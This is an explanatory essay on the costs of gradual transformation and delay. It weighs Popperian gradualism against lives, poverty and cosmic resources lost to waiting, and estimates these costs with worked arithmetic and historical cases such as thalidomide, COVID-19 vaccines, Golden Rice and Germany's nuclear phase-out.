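# The costs of slowing beneficial change, from lives lost to delay to the loss of cosmic resources

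## What is gradual transformation, and why is it said to cost too much?

Gradual transformation is deep change, in a society or in human beings themselves, that happens slowly enough for people to live with each step and judge it before taking the next. Gradualism is the view that deep change should happen this way. The changes in dispute are medicine that stops ageing, technologies that raise human abilities far above today's range, the settlement of space, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. A gradualist can want all of these and still object to how fast they arrive.

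People have worried about the speed of change since at least 1872, when Samuel Butler published his satirical novel *Erewhon*. A fictional scholar in the book is not afraid of existing machines but fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". In May 2026, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV called for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating" (The Catholic Herald, 2026). The main objection to such appeals is that, during the delay, people die of diseases that faster progress would have cured, and other losses accumulate too.

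### Why take change in steps

The best-known argument for small steps comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote in the 1940s against plans to remake whole societies from a blueprint, which he called utopian engineering. He preferred piecemeal engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens, and adjust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that the argument is mostly about evidence. Every reform has effects that nobody foresaw, and a government that sees trouble has a fair chance of finding the cause if it has changed only one thing. If it changes forty things at once, it can't tell which change caused which effect, and its planners end up improvising anyway.

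Popper's reformers at least know what they count as trouble, but deep change can take away even that knowledge. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) considers radical enhancement, which would raise human capacities far beyond anything now possible. People who had stopped ageing would probably come to care about different things, and they would then judge their decision by their new values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches people something they could learn only by going through it and changes the values by which they judge it.

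Blackford doesn't think this settles much by itself. People regularly become parents or soldiers, and they cope because they have watched others do it. But nobody has watched anyone live with radical enhancement, so there are no role models or manuals. Blackford therefore wants moderate enhancement to come first, with "successive stocktakes, decision points, and iterations". Blackford, who likes the idea of radical enhancement, claims only that there is "some reason" to go step by step. Blackford also raises a problem for gradualists. Had our ancestors foreseen how values would shift, they might have blocked changes that we now welcome, such as the fading of many sexual taboos. A society that judges each step by its present values can reject good steps as well as bad ones.

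Rapid change is also hard to keep up with. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine every discovery and upheaval from 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Human thought and conversation would not speed up along with events, and neither would the timetables of parliaments and courts. If they did, the same history would simply run faster. Instead, it would be as if technology advanced at its old rate while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

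MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the fast decade would be harder to steer than the slow century, but they don't say it would be worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds an economic concern, that the costs of adjustment may rise with the speed of change. Some economists see the "China shock", the damage that a rapid rise in Chinese imports did to American manufacturing towns, as an example. The paper calls the link plausible, which seems about right for a claim that rests on one much-debated episode.

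### What waiting costs

Opportunity cost is the good that someone gives up by choosing one course over another. When a hospital spends money on a car park, it gives up the scanner it could have bought instead. These costs are easy to overlook because nobody sees the scanner that was never bought. Critics of gradualism say that nearly all of its costs are opportunity costs, and they point to four.

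The most obvious loss from slower change is lives. The hazard rate is the chance of dying in a given year for someone who has survived until then. A constant hazard rate of 1 percent looks harmless in any single year, yet of 100 people who face it, only about 60 are alive after fifty years. People still face this risk while they deliberate, which is why the philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom doing nothing is also dangerous.

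Delaying growth also keeps people poor for longer, and a child who goes hungry for five years doesn't get those years back when growth comes.

The third cost, much further off, is the loss of cosmic resources. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so a civilisation that starts expanding into space later has fewer resources to use. Bostrom (2003) named this loss in *Astronomical Waste*.

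The last objection to gradual transformation concerns urgent goods that are worth little until they are complete. A flood wall with a gap in it still lets the water in, and some reforms likewise do nothing until every part is in place. The most important case is ending a period of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A civilisation with weapons that could destroy it faces some chance of catastrophe each year until something removes the danger. If nine-tenths of the remedy removes none of the danger, a policy of careful steps leaves people fully exposed until the last step. This objection is harder to answer than the one about lives or poverty, where the gradualist can reply that each step delivers part of the benefit.

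The strongest form of the objection is that gradualists wrongly treat the present as a safe place from which to examine the future. Anyone who recommends patience is choosing a course on which people die, and the same may be true of anyone who recommends haste. The deaths that come with patience are harder to notice because people have always died of the same causes.

Popper's own views give the objectors some support. He held that human misery is the most urgent problem of public policy, and that no one may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of a later one. He had revolutionaries in mind, but this principle is also a problem for a gradualist who asks the sick of today to wait so that their grandchildren will be safer.

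Defenders of slowing can accept all of this. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, grants that holding AI back could leave people alive now worse off and civilisation less secure against other dangers. It still argues that a wiser and better coordinated world would use "quite a lot of capability restraint". The remaining dispute is over how large the losses from delay are and what benefits it brings.

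### Four things that "slowing" can mean

Much of the argument is confused because people use one word for four different policies. Suppose a new vaccine works perfectly against an infection that kills 1,000 people a month, each dose protects only the person who gets it, and clinics could vaccinate everyone on the day the trials end. All the numbers here are invented.

A delay postpones the whole change without altering its pace. If the regulator holds the vaccine back for a year and everyone then gets it at once, 12,000 people die whom the vaccine would have saved.

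A phase-in starts on time but spreads more slowly. If clinics reach everyone at an even pace over that same year, in no particular order, the average person waits six months and about 6,000 people die. The order can matter more than the pace. If one-tenth of the population accounts for 80% of the deaths and the clinics treat that tenth first, about 1,800 die.

Reordering, or changing what comes first, is the idea behind differential progress, which means speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. It can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on what it delays. Suppose the regulator can review only one product at a time. If it reviews the vaccine before a treatment for baldness, some people stay bald for a few extra months. If it reviews the baldness treatment first, 1,000 people die for every month that review takes.

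Giving up for good means the regulator bans the vaccine. The deaths then continue indefinitely at 1,000 a month, unless another remedy is found.

These policies also differ in what people learn from them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where people learn about a technology by using more of it, from learning by waiting, where knowledge grows with time while the scale of use stays fixed. Learning by doing risks spreading something harmful that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting postpones the gains. If a vaccine sits in a warehouse for a year, doctors learn nothing new about side effects too rare to show up in the trials, though they may keep learning from the trial volunteers. A phase-in provides both kinds of evidence, and both are needed to detect harms that are rare and slow to appear.

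Koh and Sanguanmoo then model a regulator facing a firm that stands to gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or to suffer less if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns. They prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is a managed phase-in, in which the regulator caps how far the technology may scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The proof assumes that scaling up is irreversible, so the case for the cap is presumably weaker where people can easily undo a step.

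Real proposals fit different categories among the four. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for putting off superintelligence until 2040, which is mainly a delay (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A moratorium on digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences of their own, would be closer to reordering. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists as one point in its favour that people would probably lose little in the near term, since they could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. The long reflection, a proposed period for working out what is of value before taking irreversible steps, is a delay that might last for centuries or far longer.

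Other proposals are harder to classify. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration against building it. As written, the treaty would mean giving up superintelligence for good, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, which would make the ban a very long delay.

### Whose good counts

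Even people who agree on the policy and all the facts can disagree about how much is lost by gradual transformation, because they disagree about whose good to count. For example, a couple might be deciding whether to have a child who would have a happy life. On the impersonal view, that happy life is itself a reason to have the child, because the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist also count. On the person-affecting view, it is no reason, because if the couple stay childless, no child has missed out. This view counts only how life goes for people who exist or will exist anyway.

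If scientists had a treatment that ends ageing, there might be some chance that releasing it today would kill everyone, while waiting a hundred years would let them make it perfectly safe. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then and would never receive the treatment. On the person-affecting view, a real chance of catastrophe may therefore be worth taking. On the impersonal view, a hundred years is a short delay in a history that could last millions of years, and extinction would eliminate that whole future, so even a small chance of catastrophe is a strong reason to wait.

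The choice of view also changes which losses look large. Death and poverty among people alive now matter on both views. The loss of distant galaxies matters enormously on the impersonal view but hardly at all on the person-affecting view, unless people alive today live long enough to use those galaxies.

In practice, the person-affecting view comes close to counting only people alive today. It also counts people who "will exist anyway", such as a baby due next month. But a large change in the pace of history alters who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations almost everyone's existence depends on which pace is chosen.

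Some people instead give the far future little weight because they doubt that anyone can predict well enough what would help future people, whether or not those people matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that hardly anyone would accept devastating losses over the coming decades, in war or in medicine, because of a calculation that enormous benefits would follow in the very distant future.

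A calculation that counts only people now alive can also include what they care about beyond their own years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to Bostrom's recent calculations partly because they cover only the well-being of people now alive, which leaves out the concern that he and many others have for future generations.

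## How many lives, and how much poverty, does a year of delay cost?

About 63 million people died in 2025, according to United Nations data in Ritchie and Mathieu's regularly updated *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023). That is roughly 173,000 people a day. Bostrom uses 170,000 a day for the deaths that continue if nobody builds superintelligence. The number of lives lost to each day's delay is smaller than this, because it includes only people the delayed change would have saved, and no change on offer would save everyone.

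Most people die of diseases of later life. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), 61 million people died in 2023. Ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, killed 9.5 million of them, and stroke killed 6.8 million. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, killed 3.6 million. Dementia, diabetes and lung cancer killed about 2 million each. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) attributes 10.3 million deaths, about one in six, to infections, malnutrition and the complications of pregnancy and birth.

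### The arithmetic

Suppose a change would prevent a share *s* of the *D* deaths that happen each year. If the whole change comes *d* years late, the delay costs

*s × D × d* lives.

If *s* = 0.3 and *D* = 62 million, a one-year delay results in 18.6 million deaths that the change would have prevented, or about 51,000 a day. This value of *D* lies between WHO's total for 2023 and the UN's for 2025. The value of *s* is high, because preventing 30% of all deaths would require something like ending heart disease, stroke and dementia, which together killed 18.4 million people in 2023.

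A phase-in needs one more step. If a treatment spreads evenly from nobody to everybody over *R* years, then on average half of the people who need it during those years don't have it, and *s × D × R* / 2 people die whom instant coverage would have saved. Stretching the phase-in from *R* to *R′* years therefore costs an extra

*s × D × (R′ − R)* / 2 lives.

With the same numbers, having the treatment spread over 20 years instead of 10 leads to 93 million more deaths. A five-year delay would lead to just as many, unless the people at greatest risk are treated first during the slower spread, because in both cases the average person gets the treatment five years later.

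Both formulas hold *D* fixed, but it will change as the world's population ages. Statistics Times (2025) gives a UN projection of 122.9 million deaths in 2100. For the same *s*, a year's delay at the end of the century would lead to about twice as many deaths as a year's delay now.

Ordinary progress, however, reduces the number of deaths that delay would cause. WHO reports that 62% fewer people died of HIV and AIDS in 2023 than in 2000. Over the same years, deaths in high-income countries fell by 18% for heart disease and 26% for stroke, even though those populations grew older. Doctors and health ministries would presumably continue this progress during any delay. So *s* should be the share of deaths that a change would prevent beyond those they would prevent anyway, and that share shrinks as they prevent more.

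### From deaths to years of life

Someone whom a new drug saves from a heart attack will still die of something. WHO's figures contain a recent example. Deaths from pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections went back up after 2022, to 2.7 million in 2023, and WHO puts this down to the partial control of COVID-19, a competing risk. Some of the people whom COVID-19 would have killed in 2021 lived long enough to die of another infection. (The end of masks and lockdowns may have contributed too.)

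Preventing a death only postpones it, so it makes more sense to count the years of life gained. That number depends on the risks the survivors face afterwards.

The pessimistic case is that people saved by a cure keep ageing and other causes of death stay as dangerous as they are today. An adult's chance of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. A cure that removed 30% of the risk of death at every age would therefore make an 80-year-old about as safe as a 76-year-old is now, and the average adult would live only about four years longer. The whole gain would go to the three in ten people who would have died of the disease, and they would each live about 14 years longer on average.

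The GBD collaborators use a more generous standard. They estimate how much longer each person would have lived if, from the age at which they died, they had faced the lowest death rates found in any country. By this measure, the world lost 1.81 billion years of life in 2023, or about 30 years per death.

Medicine might also stop people from ageing. Bostrom supposes that everyone could permanently keep a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

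| What the survivors face | Years gained per death prevented | Years of life lost to a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ageing and today's other causes of death | about 14 | 0.26 billion |
| The lowest death rates in any country today | about 30 | 0.56 billion |
| No ageing | about 1,400 | 26 billion |

All three rows start from the same 18.6 million deaths, and the last is a hundred times the first. Even the last figure is too low, because a world without ageing would also have a much larger *s*. If all 8.2 billion people alive faced a 0.07% risk, fewer than 6 million would die each year, so *s* would be about 0.9 and a one-year delay would lead to about 56 million deaths. The claim that delay does astronomical harm to people now alive is therefore mostly a claim about ageing. If the change would cure several major diseases but not stop ageing, the losses from delay would still be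 terrible, but of the same order as those that health ministries already deal with.

### How much could faster progress prevent, and how soon?

The best-known case for a large *s* arriving soon is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and forecasts that they would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. That progress might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years.

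Amodei reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. If a lack of good thinking is holding biology back, millions of excellent thinkers might make such discoveries ten times as often. Amodei doubts that they could make them a hundred times as often, because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

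This forecast comes from someone who sells AI, and Amodei acknowledges that his list of cures is "not based on any rigorous methodology". No one can check the forecast against results yet, because the 5 to 10 years begin only once AI of that kind exists. But people can already check its assumption that a shortage of good thinking is what holds medicine back.

Work published in 2026 suggests that this is true of some fields and much less true of medicine. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI speeds up a field to the extent that researchers can check its results easily. Software can verify proofs automatically in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so AI has sped up those fields first. Medical researchers have to test their ideas on living bodies. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes the most favourable assumption, that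 AI does nearly every computer-based scientific task better and more cheaply than people, and concludes that physical evidence, validation and institutions with the authority to grant approval would then become the harder constraints. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also identifies validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for governments and funders.

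Clinical trials limit how much faster laboratory work can speed up a new drug. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes 12 years to get from first idea to pharmacy, with 5 years in the laboratory and 7 in clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the whole process still takes seven and a half years. AI could also develop many more drugs at once, so that many cures would arrive after the first seven and a half years, but only if there were enough clinics and volunteers to test them all. Finding suitable patients is already a bottleneck. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could ease it by searching health records for people who qualify.

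Amodei points out that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. The effect of a drug that works very well shows up sooner and in fewer patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

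The vaccines were close to ideal for fast testing, though, because the disease was everywhere and struck within days, so unvaccinated volunteers soon began to fall ill. Treatments for ageing would be among the hardest to test quickly. A trial that waits to see whether people live to 120 takes decades however well the drug works, and Amodei accepts that researchers would first need reliable biological markers of ageing to see early whether a treatment was working. So the row of the table with by far the largest losses is also the one where testing is likely to take longest.

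Slow trials alone don't reduce the harm from delay. If every cure needs seven years of testing, starting a year late still means finishing a year late. Delay does less harm if laboratories already have more promising drugs than clinics can test. A year's pause in AI then mostly shortens the queue, and patients may get their cures only a few months later. But better AI might improve the drugs in the queue as well as adding to them, and it might replace some trials with accurate simulations. Nobody knows how these effects balance out, but the formula can account for them with one more factor, the fraction of a delay in AI that reaches patients. If *s* is 0.1 and half of the delay reaches patients, a one-year pause means about 3 million lives lost, which is a sixth of the earlier figure and more than four times the number of people malaria kills in a year.

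### What delay does to poverty

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts their number at 811 million, or one person in ten, and the rate hasn't changed since 2019. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year. The choice of poverty line affects the count more than the difference between these two sources. When the World Bank raised the line from $2.15 to $3 in June 2025, it added 125 million people to the count, according to bne IntelliNews' *Extreme poverty falling steadily* (2025). Another 2.9 billion people live above the $3 line but on less than $8.30 a day.

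About 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990. The number has fallen since then, and the World Bank attributes most of the fall to broad economic growth in East and South Asia.

Because growth compounds, small differences in pace make large differences in how long people stay poor. Someone living on $2 a day whose income grows by 2% a year crosses the $3 line for extreme poverty after about 20 years. At 10% a year, which several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, it takes a little over four. If the switch from 2% to 10% comes a year late, this person stays in extreme poverty for about ten months longer, and their income remains about 7% lower than it would have been for as long as the fast growth lasts. The gap is 16 cents a day after the first year and nearly a dollar a day after twenty, though by then they are living on more than $12 a day and a dollar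 presumably matters less to them.

The fall in extreme poverty has slowed since 2013, although nobody chose to slow it. The World Bank estimates that 243 million fewer people would be extremely poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000 to 2013 pace. If that gap opened evenly from 2013 onwards, the slowdown has already added about 1.6 billion person-years of extreme poverty. The comparison is probably too harsh, because much of the earlier progress came from Asian countries that now have far fewer very poor people. Keeping up that pace would have taken similar booms in places that have never had one.

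Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which AI helps developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000 a year, would reach China's present level within 5 to 10 years. It would need about the full ten years, since growth of 20% a year multiplies income about sixfold in that time. But Amodei calls this a goal rather than what happens by default, and is less confident about growth than about cures.

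That caution seems right, given where poor people live. The World Bank projects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will be in sub-Saharan Africa, in places with conflict, fragile government or both. Mahler (2026) finds in *Extreme Poverty* that more than half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Even excellent economic advice is of limited use to a government that doesn't control much of its territory. The World Bank's director for poverty, quoted in the Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025), says that countries need broad-based growth "but also much more", including better schools, health care and institutions.

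Faster AI might also make poverty worse. Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. The World Bank estimates that extreme poverty would fall by nearly half if poor workers earned about as much as comparable workers who aren't poor. The East Asian economies grew rich largely by exporting goods, which gave large numbers of people better-paid work. If machines can do that work more cheaply, countries that haven't yet industrialised may not be able to grow rich the same way, and Amodei lists this among the challenges still to solve. Unlike the argument about deaths, which is over how large the benefit of speed would be, the argument about poverty is still partly over whether there would be a benefit.

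### Remedies that already exist

The GBD collaborators estimate that in 2023 diarrhoeal diseases killed 1.1 million people, tuberculosis 1 million and malaria 0.7 million. Antibiotics cure most tuberculosis. A cheap solution of sugar and salts prevents most deaths from diarrhoea, and bed nets and inexpensive drugs prevent most deaths from malaria. Most of these people died because a known remedy didn't reach them.

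The infections, nutritional diseases and complications of birth that cause one death in six account for 31% of the years of life lost, because so many of the victims are small children. Each malaria death means about 73 years of life lost. In sub-Saharan Africa the average age at death is 36 for males and 38 for females, compared with 75 and 81 in high-income countries. The gap is partly due to the region's young population, which has fewer people to die in old age, but much of it is due to children dying of causes that rarely kill children elsewhere.

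The pattern is similar for the diseases of later life. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* records about 18 million deaths from noncommunicable diseases before the age of 70 in 2021, 82% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Scimex reports that, according to Global Burden of Disease researchers, tackling known risks such as obesity and high blood sugar could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. Reducing those risks is difficult in practice, however, partly because losing weight is hard.

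New cures would face the same obstacles. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, so *s* would be only half as large for people there over that period. The first cures may also suit richer patients better. Physics World describes findings that AI tools steer researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, and WHO notes that many low-income countries lack good records even of causes of death.

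Remedies do spread, given money and time. HIV drugs have, and deaths of children under five have fallen by 63% since 1990, according to *2024 Under 5 Child Mortality*, gdea's newsletter summary of UN figures. New inventions can also make remedies easier to distribute. Amodei gives the example of malaria, which health workers have to treat repeatedly because people keep catching it. A vaccine that people needed only once would be far easier to deliver.

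A gradualist can fairly say that deaths from diarrhoea and tuberculosis are mostly not a cost of slowing AI, because governments and donors could prevent them at any pace of invention. This removes a few million deaths a year from *s*. But the argument doesn't apply to people with heart disease or dementia, who need treatments that don't exist yet. A gradualist who wants to save lives through better distribution would also have to show that slowing AI frees money or staff for clinics. Otherwise, slowing AI would save no children from malaria, and more people would die of heart disease.

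## What have past delays and past haste cost?

Estimates of what a future change would save rest on guesses about that change, but real figures exist for some past decisions, covering the costs of both delay and haste. The best-documented cases are drugs, vaccines, a genetically modified crop and nuclear power.

### Drugs after thalidomide

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries later gave pregnant women for nausea. It caused more than 10,000 babies to be born with stunted limbs and other injuries, and around 40% of them died at birth or soon after. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better safety data, and the drug never went on sale. The FDA counted 17 American cases, while West Germany, with less than a third of the population, had several thousand.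 Americans lost very little by waiting, because they had other sedatives.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and now they also had to prove that it worked before selling it. This was an odd lesson to draw from thalidomide, because the drug was an effective sedative and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to estimate what the amendments cost. He used the years before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and valued the missing ones by what buyers would have paid for them. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he found the amendments halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the share that didn't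 work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

Nobody disputes that fewer drugs appeared. A 1985 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the number of innovative drugs fell from 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, while development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. People disagree about what caused the decline and what the missing drugs were worth. Drug companies may have used up the easier discoveries, and thalidomide would have made them more careful under any law. Economists later compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced the same science without the American amendments. British companies' output of new drugs per pound spent on research also fell, but by less, so the law probably explains part of the American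 decline.

Another objection to Peltzman's way of valuing drugs is that it assumes doctors and patients can tell which drugs work. Congress based the amendments on the belief that they often can't, and the FDA's review of drugs already on the market suggests that Congress was at least partly right. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of some 3,400 older products ineffective, though people had been buying them for years.

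Critics of the FDA have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Peltzman's method. Besides comparing the years before and after 1962, *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) makes comparisons with countries that approved the same drugs sooner and with off-label prescribing, where doctors use an approved drug for a condition the FDA never reviewed it for. Off-label use is common and mostly goes well, which the critics take as a sign that proof of efficacy isn't worth the wait. But these drugs have all passed the FDA's tests for some other condition, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen without those tests.

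Tests before sale can also miss serious harms. The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999 after a six-month priority review. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, and Merck argued that the older drug must be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk compared with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A longer review in 1999 might have prevented some of them. But most of the harm came after 2000, when the company and the regulator were slow to act on an existing warning, which is hard to call haste. A cap on the number of users until the heart question was settled would have helped more than another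 year of laboratory work.

### Vaccines

The polio vaccine of 1955 is a purer case of speed doing harm. The US government licensed it within hours of hearing that the field trial had succeeded. One manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had failed to kill all the virus in some batches, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Officials halted vaccination, tightened the manufacturing rules and started again within weeks. Polio was then paralysing thousands of American children a year, so a year's delay would very likely have done more harm than the Cutter batches did.

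Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. About 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease, or roughly 40,000 over the three weeks. Only a small part of those deaths can be attributed to the review. Pfizer kept manufacturing while the FDA read the data, so earlier approval would have brought forward only the few million doses already in store. Around 5,000 nursing-home residents were dying each week, and at a rough guess, getting those doses to them three weeks sooner might have saved 10,000 lives.

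Distribution was also slow. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about 3 million. The shortfall was larger worldwide. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year. They also estimated that another 600,000 people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

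These figures depend heavily on how many people the virus would otherwise have infected and killed. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented only 2.5 million deaths over more than four years. If they are right, the losses from slow rollout were smaller too. Even so, the case for the speed of 2020 looks strong. *Peltzman Revisited*, which returns to the 1973 question with recent data, finds that accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines changed the course of the whole economy as well as people's health.

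### Golden Rice

Ordinary rice grains contain no vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice carries two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but in 2012 no country had approved it for farming.

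Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated the harm that decade of delay did in India. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend in ill health, weighted by severity. India loses about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. Using the most pessimistic published forecast, they assumed that the rice would prevent about 204,000 of them a year, or 9%, which comes to 2 million over ten years. They then discounted later years at 3% annually, since economists usually value future benefits less than present ones, and arrived at 1.4 million. News reports usually describe this as 1.4 million life-years lost, but the figure includes blindness and illness as well as death.

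Wesseler and Zilberman also asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense. They estimated the net value of introducing the rice immediately at $2.76 billion. Suppose the government expects to wait about ten years to find out whether the feared harm is real, with an even chance that it isn't. Waiting is then worth about 39% of the $2.76 billion, since half the time the rice arrives late and half the time it never arrives. So waiting is better only if the feared harm exceeds the remaining 61%, or $1.7 billion, which is 85 times what the programme would have cost. The sooner the government expects an answer, the less harm it needs to fear for waiting to make sense, so opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision.

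All this assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* treats this as fact, describing the rice as ready except for regulatory approval. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, argued in 2016 that it still wasn't ready, because in field trials it had yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Early versions also contained far less beta-carotene than later ones, with levels ranging from 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram across versions.

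The critics seem to be right about the 2002 date, which was a forecast by the rice's developers. If breeders would have needed until 2009 anyway, regulation accounts for three of the ten years, and the undiscounted loss falls from 2 million to about 600,000. But regulation probably slowed the breeding too. Breeders needed permission for field trials, and regulators wanted them to remove marker genes that had no known effect on safety, which took a lot of time. Nobody can say exactly when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

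### Nuclear power

The energy cases are the reverse, because the safer technology was already in use. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied all the electricity that reactors produced from 1971 to 2009. They multiplied the amount of electricity by the death rate for each source. Coal kills about 29 people per terawatt-hour (roughly what a large reactor produces in six weeks), mostly through air pollution, while natural gas kills about 3 and nuclear power 0.07. Assuming that coal would have replaced about 95% of the nuclear output and gas the rest, they estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths. The same method attributes about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power.

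The estimated death rate for coal could be four times too high or too low, so the total could be under half a million or above seven million. The total depends even more on which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. If gas had replaced all of it, the total would be about a tenth as large. Kharecha and Hansen also left out risks they couldn't quantify, including the spread of nuclear weapons.

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that renewables and energy efficiency cut emissions better than reactors do. In their *Response to Comment*, Kharecha and Hansen replied that plants that run continuously, such as coal plants, are best replaced by others that do the same. The objection has some force for future decisions but much less for past ones, because renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity even in the 2000s.

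Germany is a better test, because it closed working reactors for reasons unrelated to their costs or condition. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline almost at once and never restarted them. Two more had closed by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. On average, the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, imports about 10 and gas about 8.

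Jarvis and colleagues used the plants' reported emissions to estimate that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Applying Kharecha and Hansen's death rate for coal to the extra hard coal alone gives a similar figure, about 800. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from air-quality monitors near the plants, their estimate of the damage was about half as large. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, far above even the largest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste storage. The published version (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

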